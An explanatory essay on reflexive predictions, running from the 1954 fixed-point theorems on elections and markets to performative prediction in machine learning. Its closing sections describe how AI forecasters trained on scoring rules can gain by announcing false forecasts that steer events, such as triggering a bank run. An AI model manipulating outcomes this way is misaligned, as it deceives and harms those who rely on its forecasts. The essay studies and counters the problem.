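Economists were coming to value such theorems at the time. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that the proofs by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani appeared in the same year as Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's proof of the existence of a general equilibrium, a set of prices that balances supply and demand in every market at once.

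### Grunberg and Modigliani's market

Grunberg and Modigliani made the argument for prices, and Palacio-Vera describes their result as more general than Simon's. They modelled the market for an ordinary commodity as a set of simultaneous equations. The price that the market reaches depends on the price that suppliers expected when they decided how much to produce, and their expectations depend on the public prediction. Solving the equations for every possible prediction P gives the actual price p as a function of it:

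p = R(P).

This is Simon's f with prices in place of votes. A correct public prediction is a price P* for which R(P*) = P*.

In an invented example of such a market, farmers expect wheat to sell for $240 a tonne because that was last year's price. If they plant on that expectation, the harvest price will be $180. For every dollar less they expect, they plant less and the harvest price rises by 50 cents. An economist can correctly predict $180 if she keeps her forecast private. If she announces $180 and the farmers believe her, they plant less and the price rises to $210. If she announces $200 and they believe her, the price is $200.

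The right announcement also depends on how far the farmers believe her. If they ignore her, they still expect $240, and the right announcement is $180, the same as her private prediction. If they expect a price halfway between last year's and her forecast, the right announcement is $192, because they then expect $216 and the price comes out at $192. Palacio-Vera stresses that there is a different P* for every way suppliers might form their expectations.

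Grunberg and Modigliani proved that P* exists if the variables in the model are bounded and the functions connecting them are continuous over the relevant range. The price of wheat is bounded because it cannot fall below zero or rise above what buyers can pay. Between those limits, the proof is the same as for vote shares. In their conclusion, which Rochberg quotes, they described the two conditions as "sufficient, though not necessary". A response function with a jump may still cross the diagonal somewhere else. For example, if a candidate gets 48% of the vote after any forecast below 90% and 60% after any forecast above it, a published forecast of 48% comes true.

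They also claimed that the world normally satisfies both conditions, which is a claim about markets and voters that no theorem can establish.

If the farmers understood the market as well as the economist does, they would expect $200 without her help, because it is the only price that their planting would bring about if they expected it. In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed that economists assume roughly this about everyone, and his theory of *rational expectations* later transformed the study of the whole economy. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports that Muth built on the 1954 proofs, although Modigliani and Simon both took a negative view of rational expectations.

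### Is private prediction the hard part?

Grunberg and Modigliani argued that if correct private prediction is possible, then correct public prediction is possible too. They did not claim that anyone could predict prices, and they said their argument had no bearing on whether correct private prediction is possible. They concluded that the major difficulties of prediction in social science "turn out to be those of private prediction".

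This is true only if private prediction includes predicting how people would react to a forecast. The economist who expects $180 knows what will happen if she keeps quiet. To find $200, she also has to know what would happen if she announced $180, $190 or $210, including how far the farmers would believe her and how much wheat they would plant in each case. If she can make all these conditional predictions in private, she has R, and the theorem shows that there is a right figure to announce. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that the reaction "can conceptually be known and taken into account". But an economist may be excellent at predicting prices when she publishes nothing and have no idea how people would respond to her forecast.

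Public prediction can also succeed where private prediction would fail. The man who started the rumour about Merton's bank would have been wrong if he had kept his opinion to himself, but his public prediction was correct. Palacio-Vera finds the same in a model where everyone does what they expect others to do: if people fully believe the forecaster, he can be right in public even when he could not have made a correct private prediction.

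Elections are probably closer to what Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind, because voters have reasons to move in both directions. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman 1986) models the bandwagon as a sensible response to ignorance. Voters who do not know how competent the candidates are cannot trust the candidates' own claims, so they treat a good poll as a sign that better-informed voters have found the candidate able. But a candidate may also poll well because the public has moved towards his politics, and a poll does not separate the two causes. When the country shifts to the right, ignorant voters partly mistake the shift for competence, and the right-wing candidate wins by more than he would have without polls or with a well-informed electorate.

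In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. They note that published work disagrees about how strong each effect is. If both occur in the same town, they partly cancel out. A review that Rochberg summarised in 1967 found no evidence that polls and early returns had a large net effect on results, though it could not rule out a small one.

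A slope of 0.2 in either direction would therefore be a high estimate. Even with that slope, if the pollster publishes her private figure of 48%, her readers' reactions cause an error of only 0.4 points. If she interviewed a thousand randomly chosen voters, sampling error alone could easily have put her private figure off by two or three points.

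## Does the correct public forecast exist, and can anyone find it?

Simon's proof needs a response function without jumps, but votes come in whole numbers. If a voter changes her mind when the printed figure passes 49.3, the candidate's total jumps by one vote at that point. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon therefore had no right to use continuous variables. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection after a reviewer criticised his book *Impossibility*. In a 1998 letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, *In short*, he wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

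Both men were right that the theorem does not strictly apply to an electorate. How much this matters depends on the size of the jumps.

### How much damage a jump does

Suppose a candidate gets 51% if the newspaper forecasts less than 50%, but 49% if it forecasts 50% or more, because some of his supporters then feel safe staying at home. No forecast the newspaper prints can be correct, but a forecast of 50% is off by only one point, half the gap between the two results.

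A pollster can always do about this well. As in Simon's proof, the vote must go from above the forecast to below it somewhere as the printed figure rises. If the vote jumps there, the forecast lies between the results on either side of the jump, so it is within half the jump of at least one of them. By printing that figure, or one slightly below it, she can keep her error to barely more than half the jump.

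Suppose there are a million voters and no two of them switch at the same printed figure. Each jump in the result is then a single vote, so some forecast is right to within one vote, or 0.0001 percentage points. The pollster may need many decimal places to print it. If the newspaper allows only one, rounding can move her figure by up to 0.05 points, and voters' reactions to the change may add to the error. Even if the result fell 1.5 points for every point added to the printed forecast, the total error would be at most an eighth of a point.

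Aubert's objection matters more when many voters share a tipping point, and election rules can create one. In Germany, a party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. Suppose that supporters of a large party vote for a small ally if the newspaper puts the ally below 5%, and otherwise vote for their own party. The ally gets 5.5% with the borrowed votes and 4.5% without them. If a pollster prints 5%, she is wrong by only half a point, but the ally stays out of parliament. If she prints 4.9%, the ally gets in. Her percentages are nearly right, but like the predictor facing the box with two lamps, she can't publish a correct answer to the question that matters most to readers, which is whether the ally gets in.

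### What can mathematics prove about elections?

Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish any fact, even a fact about what is possible. He thought the proof was redundant, since experience already shows that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

He was right that no theorem can tell us how voters behave, but Simon proved only that some forecast is correct if the vote changes without jumps as the published forecast changes.

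Simon used more mathematics than he needed to refute the sceptics, since a single example is enough, such as the town where a forecast of 49 comes true. But his theorem also proves that a correct figure exists for every continuous reaction, however strong. Experience cannot show this, because voters may have ignored the forecasts that came true.

Aubert distrusted mathematical modelling in the social sciences generally. In the introduction to a 1984 article, he complained that in many academic circles the best way to impress or silence a colleague is to refer to a deep theorem (introduction reproduced in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*).

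*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, which appeared in the same 1982 issue of *Inquiry* as Aubert's objections, describes the burden of Simon's proof as "protosociological" rather than mathematical. The proof does assume that each printed figure has one definite effect on the vote, which is a claim about society and may be false. A forecast of 48 might lead to a result of 47 one week and 51 another, depending on the mood of the town. In that case, f(P) can stand for the average result after a forecast of P. If that average changes without jumps as P changes, some forecast is right on average, though it may be wrong in any one election.

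The same article objects to treating people's reactions to knowledge about themselves as a strange irregularity. The complaint is fair to make about social scientists who regard such reactions as a nuisance, but Simon, in his response function, treats a voter's reaction to a poll like any other influence on her vote.

Simon replied in that issue and returned to the subject fifteen years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon 1997). Barrow wanted to explain how Simon could have proved possible what Popper and MacKay had apparently proved impossible, and concluded that Simon's proof was invalid. But the three results do not conflict, because a pollster does not have to compute her own output early or make a forecast that passes MacKay's tests.

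### When the forecast changes its own data

In a market, a correct forecast may fail to exist for a different reason. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy where people trade under uncertainty. He asked whether some public forecast would be statistically correct if people believed it, which roughly means right on average given the data behind it. He found that such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

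An invented example shows one way this can happen. Each autumn an agency watches how much grain merchants are buying and forecasts the spring price. Harvests abroad make the spring price $200 in half of all years and $100 in the rest. The merchants don't know which kind of year it is, and they buy 1,000 extra tonnes for every $10 of the forecast price. They also buy 10,000 tonnes more in the $100 years, because storage happens to be cheap then.

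| Agency's forecast | Purchases in $200 years | Purchases in $100 years |
|---|---|---|
| $150 in every year | 25,000 tonnes | 35,000 tonnes |
| $200 or $100, according to the year | 30,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |

If the agency forecasts $150 every year, it can tell from purchases which kind of year it is, so it should have forecast $200 in one kind and $100 in the other. But if it forecasts those amounts, purchases are the same in both kinds of year, and the agency can't tell them apart and should forecast $150 again. So no forecast is correct given the data it produces.

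This example requires the two effects to cancel exactly. If merchants bought 11,000 tonnes more in the $100 years, a careful agency could tell the years apart and forecast correctly, but one with rough figures still could not. Jordan claimed only that a correct forecast *may* not exist, which leaves open how often this happens.

### Finding the figure by correction

Even when a correct figure exists, the pollster can calculate it only if she knows the response function, including how far readers will believe her. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and points out that a forecaster may never learn the correct figure. An election gives her only one point on the response function. If she publishes 48% and the candidate gets 51%, voters may have felt sorry for him, but her sample may have been bad or his rival may have had a scandal on the last day.

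She could try to find the figure by trial and error. Suppose that near the middle of the range the response function is

f(P) = 1.23 − 1.5P.

The self-consistent forecast is 1.23/2.5 = 0.492, or 49.2%. If she starts at 48% and replaces each forecast with the result it would have produced, her forecasts get further from 49.2% every time, but they get closer if she moves only halfway towards each result.

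| Attempt | Full correction: printed | Full correction: result | Half correction: printed | Half correction: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 51 | 48 | 51 |
| Second | 51 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 48.75 |
| Third | 46.5 | 53.25 | 49.13 | 49.31 |
| Fourth | 53.25 | 43.13 | 49.22 | 49.17 |

With full correction, each error is one and a half times the size of the last and in the opposite direction. The errors cannot grow forever. The straight line would give the candidate 123% of the vote after a forecast of 0, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. If he never gets less than 40% or more than 60%, her corrected forecasts end up alternating between 40% and 60%.

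If the printed figure misses the correct one by d points, the result misses it by b × d points, where b is the slope. Full correction multiplies the error by b each time, so it works only if b is between −1 and 1. If the pollster moves a fraction a of the way towards the result, the error is multiplied by 1 − a(1 − b). With a slope of −1.5 and a = ½, that is −0.25, so each error is a quarter the size of the last. Any fraction below 0.8 would also work eventually, so she needs to know only roughly how steep the slope could be.

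A pollster who knew that the result changed linearly with the printed forecast could also find the correct forecast from two wrong ones. Raising the printed forecast from 48 to 51 lowered the result from 51 to 46.5, so each extra point in the forecast lowered the result by 1.5 points. The line through those two results meets the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result, at 49.2.

The philosopher Roger Buck conflated existence and convergence in a 1963 article on reflexive predictions, as philosophers call forecasts that affect their own outcome. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) reported him as arguing that a correct public prediction is possible provided the series of corrections converges. They called this a tempting mistake. Convergence is enough when the response has no jumps, because the corrections then approach a fixed point. But their theorem also guarantees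 a correct forecast for responses like the one in the table, where full correction fails.

This trial and error assumes that the same people respond to one forecast after another while nothing else changes. Weekly polls during a campaign come fairly close to this, since each new poll picks up reactions to the last. A forecaster gets more practice with farmers, because they plant every year.

Economists took up the stability of such markets in the early 1960s. E. A. Devletoglou linked it to correct public prediction in the title of a 1961 paper, and K. W. Rothschild studied it in 1964 with the *cobweb* model. In that model, named for the zigzag that prices trace on a graph, farmers plant according to last year's price. In the wheat market described earlier, $200 is the only price that comes true if farmers expect it. If they instead plant by last year's price, $240 one year leads to $180 the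 next, then $210, $195 and $202.50, so the price approaches $200 without any forecaster.

According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that in a stable market with a perfect public forecast, the price also approaches equilibrium in shrinking swings. But if the forecast is imperfect and farmers believe it even partly, the price never reaches equilibrium. Suppose an economist forecasts a wheat price of $210 every year. If the farmers believe her completely, wheat sells for $195 every year. If they expect a price halfway between her forecast and last year's price, it settles at $198. Without her forecast, which is only 5% too high, the price would have settled at $200.

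### People who learn from their mistakes

Palacio-Vera asks whether a forecaster can be right without knowing how far people believe her. In his model people adjust their expectations after each mistake:

Z(t+1) = Z(t) + α(Y(t) − Z(t)).

Here Z is the share of people they expect to act in a certain way, Y is the share who do, and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the last error they correct. The outcome depends on the mix of hermits, who avoid the crowd, and trackers, who follow it.

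Suppose drivers are choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, and all of them are hermits, who avoid crowds. If they expect 60% to take the bridge, 60% do. Each point above 60 that they expect lowers the actual share by one point, and each point below raises it by one. On Monday they expect 50%, so 70% take the bridge. If they fully correct their error (α = 1), they expect 70% on Tuesday, 50% take the bridge, and the share alternates between 70% and 50% forever. If they correct three quarters of the error each day, the share is 55% on Tuesday, 62.5% on Wednesday and 58.75% on Thursday, and it settles at 60%.

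A forecaster who announces 60% will therefore be right once the swings die down, even if the drivers only half believe her. She has to know the share at which traffic would settle, but not how the drivers form their expectations. A mixed group also settles, and if it has equal numbers of hermits and trackers, it settles after one round because their reactions cancel out.

If everyone is a tracker, nothing pulls the group back to a particular share, so any expectation can fulfil itself. But a public forecast then comes true only if people fully believe it. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate but knows that people will move only half as far as she says. Seven sixteenths cooperate, as she privately expected, so her public forecast is false but makes her private one come true.

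He concludes that Grunberg and Modigliani's result holds only for groups with a significant proportion of hermits. Among hermits the hard part is private prediction, as they said, but among trackers it is credibility. His conclusion depends on counting a forecast as correct if the traffic ends up where the forecaster said, even if she is wrong on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. He also requires that the group has only one resting point, that small shocks do not dislodge it, and that people reach it before it moves. Commuters might meet these conditions because they make the same choice repeatedly. Voters can't practise in this way, because each election happens once and the candidates and issues have changed by the next one.

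### Forecasting against an opponent

A forecaster who makes many forecasts can also aim to be right over the whole series, even if many of her individual forecasts miss. Statisticians call a forecaster *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses often.

An opponent who controls the rain can prevent even calibration. Suppose he reads the forecast each morning and makes it rain exactly when the figure is below 50%. Then it rains on every day with a forecast of 40% and on no day with a forecast of 60%, and no figure the forecaster uses matches how often it rains on the days she uses it. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, credit David Oakes and Philip Dawid with proving in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated against every opponent.

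Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way round this in 1998. The forecaster chooses partly at random and hides her figure until the opponent has decided. He may know her method, but he can't react to a figure he hasn't seen. She can then be calibrated with near certainty in the long run, whatever he does. But she has to keep the forecast secret while it could still affect anything, so it is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense.

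Kakade and Foster found a deterministic method whose forecasts she can publish in advance. It gives figures with many decimal places, such as 0.8606, and leaves the randomness to the readers. A reader who wants two decimals rounds this to 0.87 with a probability of 6% and to 0.86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts are then calibrated to within a small error. The published figures themselves satisfy only a weaker condition, *weak calibration*:

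(1/T) Σ w(f_t)(X_t − f_t) → 0 as the number of days T grows.

Here f_t is the forecast on day t, and X_t is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w(f) picks out the forecasts to check, such as those near 0.3, and must change gradually as f changes. Ordinary calibration also allows weights with a sharp edge, so that a forecast of 0.4999 can count while one of 0.5001 doesn't.

Against the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, the published forecasts have to end up clustered around 50%. It rains after 0.4999 and stays dry after 0.5001, so the opponent defeats every single forecast. But a reader who rounds both to 0.50 sees rain on about half of those days, as forecast. The gradual weights restore continuity to the problem, so the opponent can no longer exploit the sharp cutoff at 50%. The drawback is that the forecaster can only say "about 50%" every day, which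 doesn't help her readers decide whether to take an umbrella.

This method also applies to the chase between Holmes and Moriarty. Kakade and Foster consider a repeated game in which a forecaster publishes probabilities for every player's next move. Each player rounds the forecast at random and makes the move that would suit him best if it were right. In the long run, nearly all the forecasts are close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only his own. If Holmes and Moriarty repeated their chase every day, the forecasts would eventually stay close to the 60% that von Neumann and Morgenstern calculated. The forecaster would need only the record of past chases and would not have to know what either man wanted. But the time required can grow exponentially with the number of players and moves, so the method would take far too long for a million voters.

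Perdomo adapts such methods to the problem of 1954. He points out that Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast exists but did not show how to find one efficiently. His forecaster does not know the response function. She publishes a forecast for one person after another, such as patients at risk of heart disease, observes each outcome, and updates her rule with an online calibration method. At the end, she keeps all the rules she used and picks one at random for each new patient. Her forecasts are then approximately calibrated, overall and within many subgroups. This holds even if the response function has jumps, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits.

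In the town where the candidate gets 49% after a forecast of 50 or more and 51% otherwise, a pollster could be right on average by printing 50 slightly more than half the time and 49.9 otherwise. Because of the jump in the vote, she would still be wrong by about a point at every election.

She would also need many elections. Perdomo's simplest guarantee applies to a forecaster who wants only her overall average to be right. It bounds her error below one percentage point, with 95% confidence, after about 630,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and real learning may be much faster. A large health service could collect data on that many patients, but a national pollster gets one result every few years, from an electorate that has changed since the last one.

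Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast may be useless. Suppose there are many banks like Merton's. A bank survives if the published forecast gives it a 0% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50%, enough depositors panic for half of such banks to fail. A forecaster who publishes 50% for every bank is therefore perfectly calibrated, and checking her record would reveal no fault, but she can't say which banks will fail. If she had published 0% for every bank, none would have failed and she would have been right about all of them.

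### How strongly do voters react?

Full correction fails only if each point the newspaper adds to the candidate's forecast lowers the candidate's vote by more than a point. Researchers do not yet agree on whether a higher forecast raises or lowers a candidate's vote in real elections, let alone by how much.

Lammers and colleagues describe two natural experiments with opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out. Araújo and Gatto (2022) found a sizeable bandwagon effect among them and no underdog effect. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states. Chatterjee and Kamal (2021) found that trailing parties did better where voters could see the polls, which suggests an underdog effect.

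Lammers and colleagues also followed 1,007 Polish adults through the 2019 parliamentary election, asking them about a month beforehand how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted. Two parties were clearly ahead in the polls, at about 40% and 25%, and three trailed at 15% or less. The bandwagon effect was linked to low scores on a quiz about Polish politics, which fits the researchers' view that it comes from mental shortcuts. They also ran simulated elections in the United States and the European Union, manipulating voters' expertise and concern for fairness, and the results supported their account of both effects.

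They warn that studies of total votes can miss both effects because the two partly cancel out. This is a problem for psychologists who want to know why individuals switch, but not for the pollster, whose response function describes only the net change.

The size of a study also limits what it can detect. Suppose researchers show one group of voters a poll that puts a candidate at 50% and another group a poll that puts him at 55%. With a bandwagon slope of 0.2, the second group would give him one extra point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 39,000 voters in each group. With a slope of −1.5, the second group would give him 7.5 points less, and about 700 voters in each group would be enough.

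If slopes of −1.5 were common, ordinary studies would keep finding large underdog effects and would agree on the direction. Their disagreement suggests that net reactions are usually modest. If so, a pollster who prints her private figure will be only slightly wrong, and one who corrects it will quickly converge on the correct forecast. Elections where many voters share a tipping point, as with the German 5% rule, may be exceptions.

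A forecast can also change the result by affecting turnout, even if nobody changes their mind about the candidates. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of research on why people vote, cites several studies in which a bandwagon effect raised turnout among supporters of the leading candidate.

Actual votes may influence people more than polls do. Until 1918, British general elections took place over a fortnight or more, so later voters knew how earlier constituencies had voted. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* examines eight of these elections. They are useful for studying bandwagon effects because campaigning mostly stopped once voting began and there was little tactical voting, which can look like a bandwagon. On average, the swing towards the eventual winner peaked about halfway through the election and then declined.

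The paper explains the reversal with a model in which some voters know which party is more competent and others try to infer it from the results. After the first day, the uninformed voters take the leader's advantage as a sign that informed voters think well of that party, so they move towards it. If very many of them move, the next day's voters realise that most people must have been as uncertain as they were. The early lead is then weaker evidence of competence than they had thought, and some of them move back. The paper's results suggest that this partly explains the decline, and that later voters were also less inclined to join a bandwagon.

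In these elections, the effect of a lead depended on how people had already reacted to it. A pollster who publishes every week may face the same problem, because the slope she measures after her first poll may not hold for her third.

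## AI forecasters that change the outcome they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used this example in a 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic. The paper founded the machine-learning study of *performative prediction*, which is prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts. Until then, machine learning had mostly assumed that a model cannot affect the source of its data. The bank's model breaks this assumption because it affects this year's loans, which supply the data for next year's model.

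In their later history of the subject, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin with Morgenstern. They call the 1954 result the GMS theorem, after Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, and write that statistics and machine learning overlooked the economists' work. They contrast the 1954 proofs, which concerned one central forecast such as a price, with a bank's model that makes a separate prediction for each customer from facts like income and the number of credit lines. Customers may react by changing those facts before they apply, as well as by repaying or defaulting. The newer theory also drops the assumption that the model would predict perfectly if the bank kept its predictions private, so a model that is consistent with its own effects may not be the one with the smallest error.

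### Stable and optimal models

Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of a model with settings θ on data D, and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once the bank uses that model. A model θ_S is *stable* if no other model does better on the data that θ_S produces:

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ.

A model θ_O is *optimal* if no other model does better when we judge each model on the data it produces itself:

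Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose that 62% of a group of customers would default if the bank put their risk at 50%, and that each point the bank adds to its estimate raises the default rate by a quarter of a point. If the bank estimates 66%, the extra 16 points raise the default rate by 4 points to 66%, so the estimate is stable. Its average squared error is 0.2244, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0.

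If the bank estimates 74% instead, 68% of the customers default. The estimate is six points too high, but the average squared error falls to 0.2212. A group in which 68% default is slightly easier to predict than one in which 66% do, and this reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. No other estimate has a smaller error, so the model that minimizes error overstates the risk and causes two extra defaults for every hundred customers.

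In general, if the default rate is ½ + μ when the bank estimates ½, and the slope is ε, the stable estimate is μ/(1 − ε) above ½, which is Simon's formula for the self-consistent forecast with different letters. The optimal estimate is μ/(1 − 2ε) above ½, as long as that estimate is between 0 and 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error *learning*, or fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, or pushing the world towards something easier to fit.

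The 2020 paper proves that stable and optimal models lie close together if the model's influence is weak enough and the error measure is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that they can also be far apart. Perdomo later proved that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of calibration while having the largest possible error. The forecaster who gave every bank a 50% chance of failing came close to doing this.

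### When retraining settles down

In practice, companies deal with changing data by retraining, which means collecting recent data and fitting a new model to them. This is the pollster's full correction, in which she replaces each forecast with the result it produced. The main theorem of the 2020 paper states that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit, β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data move, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

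For a forecast of a single number with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The pollster's full correction worked under the same condition, a slope between −1 and 1. With the bank's slope of a quarter, retraining that starts from an estimate of 62% comes within a tenth of a point of 66% in three rounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the theorem an "algorithmic analog" of the 1954 result. Unlike Simon's proof, it gives the bank a procedure, but it covers only weak influence. Another theorem in the same paper is closer to Simon's. It guarantees that a stable model exists however strong the influence, as long as the data change without jumps when the model's settings change, those settings are bounded, and the error measure is convex.

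For some error measures, the pollster's slope does not determine whether retraining converges. With some measures, the best settings always lie at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever, even if the model has very little influence. The 2020 paper also includes a case like the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. No forecast is stable in that case, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1, but a forecast of ½ is still optimal because its error is smaller than any other forecast's.

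Releasing every retrained model also has a drawback, since each new model changes the data again. A company can instead improve its model several times on the same data before releasing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish these private updates from public ones, using Grunberg and Modigliani's terms. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) still cites both Morgenstern's book and the 1954 paper.

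### Several forecasts that would all come true

Simon's theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but it does not help a forecaster choose if there are several. Suppose an AI system publishes the probability P that a bank will fail, and depositors react so that the probability becomes

f(P) = 3P² − 2P³.

Setting f(P) = P gives P(2P − 1)(P − 1) = 0, so the forecasts 0, ½ and 1 all come true. If the system publishes 0, nobody panics and the bank survives. If it publishes 1, everybody withdraws their money and the bank fails.

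Suppose the system's designers train it to minimise squared error. At a self-consistent forecast P, the bank fails with probability P, so the expected error is

P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P² = P(1 − P).

This penalty is 0 for a forecast of 0 or 1 and ¼ for a forecast of ½. The system does best by publishing 0 or 1, but it scores no better for choosing the one that saves the bank.

A small change to the score would break the tie. Suppose the system gets an extra point whenever the bank fails. If its forecasts had no effect on the bank, the extra point would not change its best forecast, because no forecast would make the point more likely. But if depositors act on its forecasts, its best policy is to publish 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Squared error is strictly proper with or without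 the extra point, so two rules that both reward honest private forecasts can lead to opposite public ones.

The designers could subtract a point for each failure instead, so that the system publishes 0. They would then have to decide in advance which outcome they want for every question. A penalty for bad outcomes can also cause a forecaster to hide a real risk.

### A better score for a false forecast

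The problem remains when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p when the system announces p. The only forecast that comes true is 0.6. The expected squared error of announcing p is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The squared and cubed terms cancel, so the expected error falls steadily as the announced probability rises. It is 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 0.6 and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. A system trained to minimise this error would announce that the event is certain, and the event would happen 80% of the time. If the system were also penalised one point whenever the event happened, its total expected loss would be 0.6 + 0.4p. It would announce that the event is impossible, and the event would happen 30% of the time.

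Even a correct forecast of 60% for a yes-or-no event leaves some error, and a forecaster can reduce it by making the event more certain. Simon's pollster has no such incentive, because in his model the result is certain once the forecast is published. If she publishes 49% and the candidate gets 49%, her error is already zero.

The theory of scoring rules developed at about the same time as the 1954 proofs but mostly set this problem aside. In 1956 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most later work makes the same assumption.

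Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They call a prediction honest, or self-consistent, if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response function whose only self-consistent forecast scores worse than some other forecast. This can happen even if the probability of the outcome changes by less than the forecast does, as with the slope of 0.5 above. They also proved that for a smooth response function chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

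Squared error shows why. If the system moves slightly away from a self-consistent forecast p, its error changes at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. This rate is zero only if the forecast is ½ or the slope is zero. In the bank example, the slope happens to be zero at 0 and 1, so the system publishes honest forecasts there.

The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly people react. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Under this score, the best announcement in the example is about 82%, and the event then has a 71% chance. Developers use the same score to train language models to predict text. With squared error and a slope of only 0.2, a system whose honest forecast is 90% gets its best score by announcing 100%, and the event then has a 92% chance. In their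 simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points, but these were toy problems and do not measure how strongly people react to any real AI forecaster.

Their example of a newspaper's AI that predicts bank runs combines both problems. The probability of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true. An honest system could publish 10%, with an expected squared error of 0.09. But if it announces that a run is certain, the probability becomes 94.6% and the expected error is only 0.054. Minimising squared error would therefore produce both a false forecast and a probable bank run.

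For yes-or-no questions, better rules exist. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, the principal, meaning whoever sets the rule, can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as she likes. One rule that does this gives the forecaster

e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p)

points, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the example with a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p, the best announcement is then 0.6 + 1/K. With K = 10 the system announces 70% and the true figure is 65%, while with K = 100 it announces 61% and the true figure is 60.5%.

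The rule keeps forecasts honest, but its scale is very strange. With K = 100, an announcement of 61% wins or loses more than 10²⁶ points. The rule also doesn't prevent a system from choosing a harmful self-consistent forecast. In the first bank example, a forecast of 1 gets by far the highest score, so a system following the rule would make an honest forecast that ruined the bank. For questions with more than two answers, such as which of three candidates will win, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

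Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation. In Chan's model, which includes audits of the forecaster, a simple class of rules does remove the incentive to manipulate. That helps only where somebody can carry out such audits.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

All these results assume that the forecaster accounts for its own influence when it seeks the best score. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training methods that leave that influence out. In the example where the probability is q = 0.3 + 0.5p, a small increase in the announcement p changes the expected squared error in two ways. The announcement moves relative to q, which changes the error at the rate 2(p − q), and q moves, which changes the error at the rate 0.5(1 − 2p).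 At the honest forecast of 0.6, the first rate is 0 and the second is −0.1, so a method that counts both will raise the announcement.

A *stop-gradient* is an instruction in the training software to treat some quantity as fixed. Here it removes the second rate, and the announcement settles at 0.6. Ordinary training often has the same effect, because the training algorithm adjusts each forecast towards the outcome as if the outcome had been fixed. In historical records the outcomes are already fixed, so the system gains no advantage from influence when it trains on them.

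With small enough adjustments, training of this kind converges to a self-consistent forecast if it starts near that forecast and the slope of the response function there is less than 1. In the first bank example the slope at ½ is 1.5, so training moves towards 0 if it starts at 49% and towards 1 if it starts at 51%. Treutlein and Hudson regard this as safer than a system that optimises its choice of forecast, because the result depends on the starting point and the details of training, not on a goal, but they admit that the result could still be bad.

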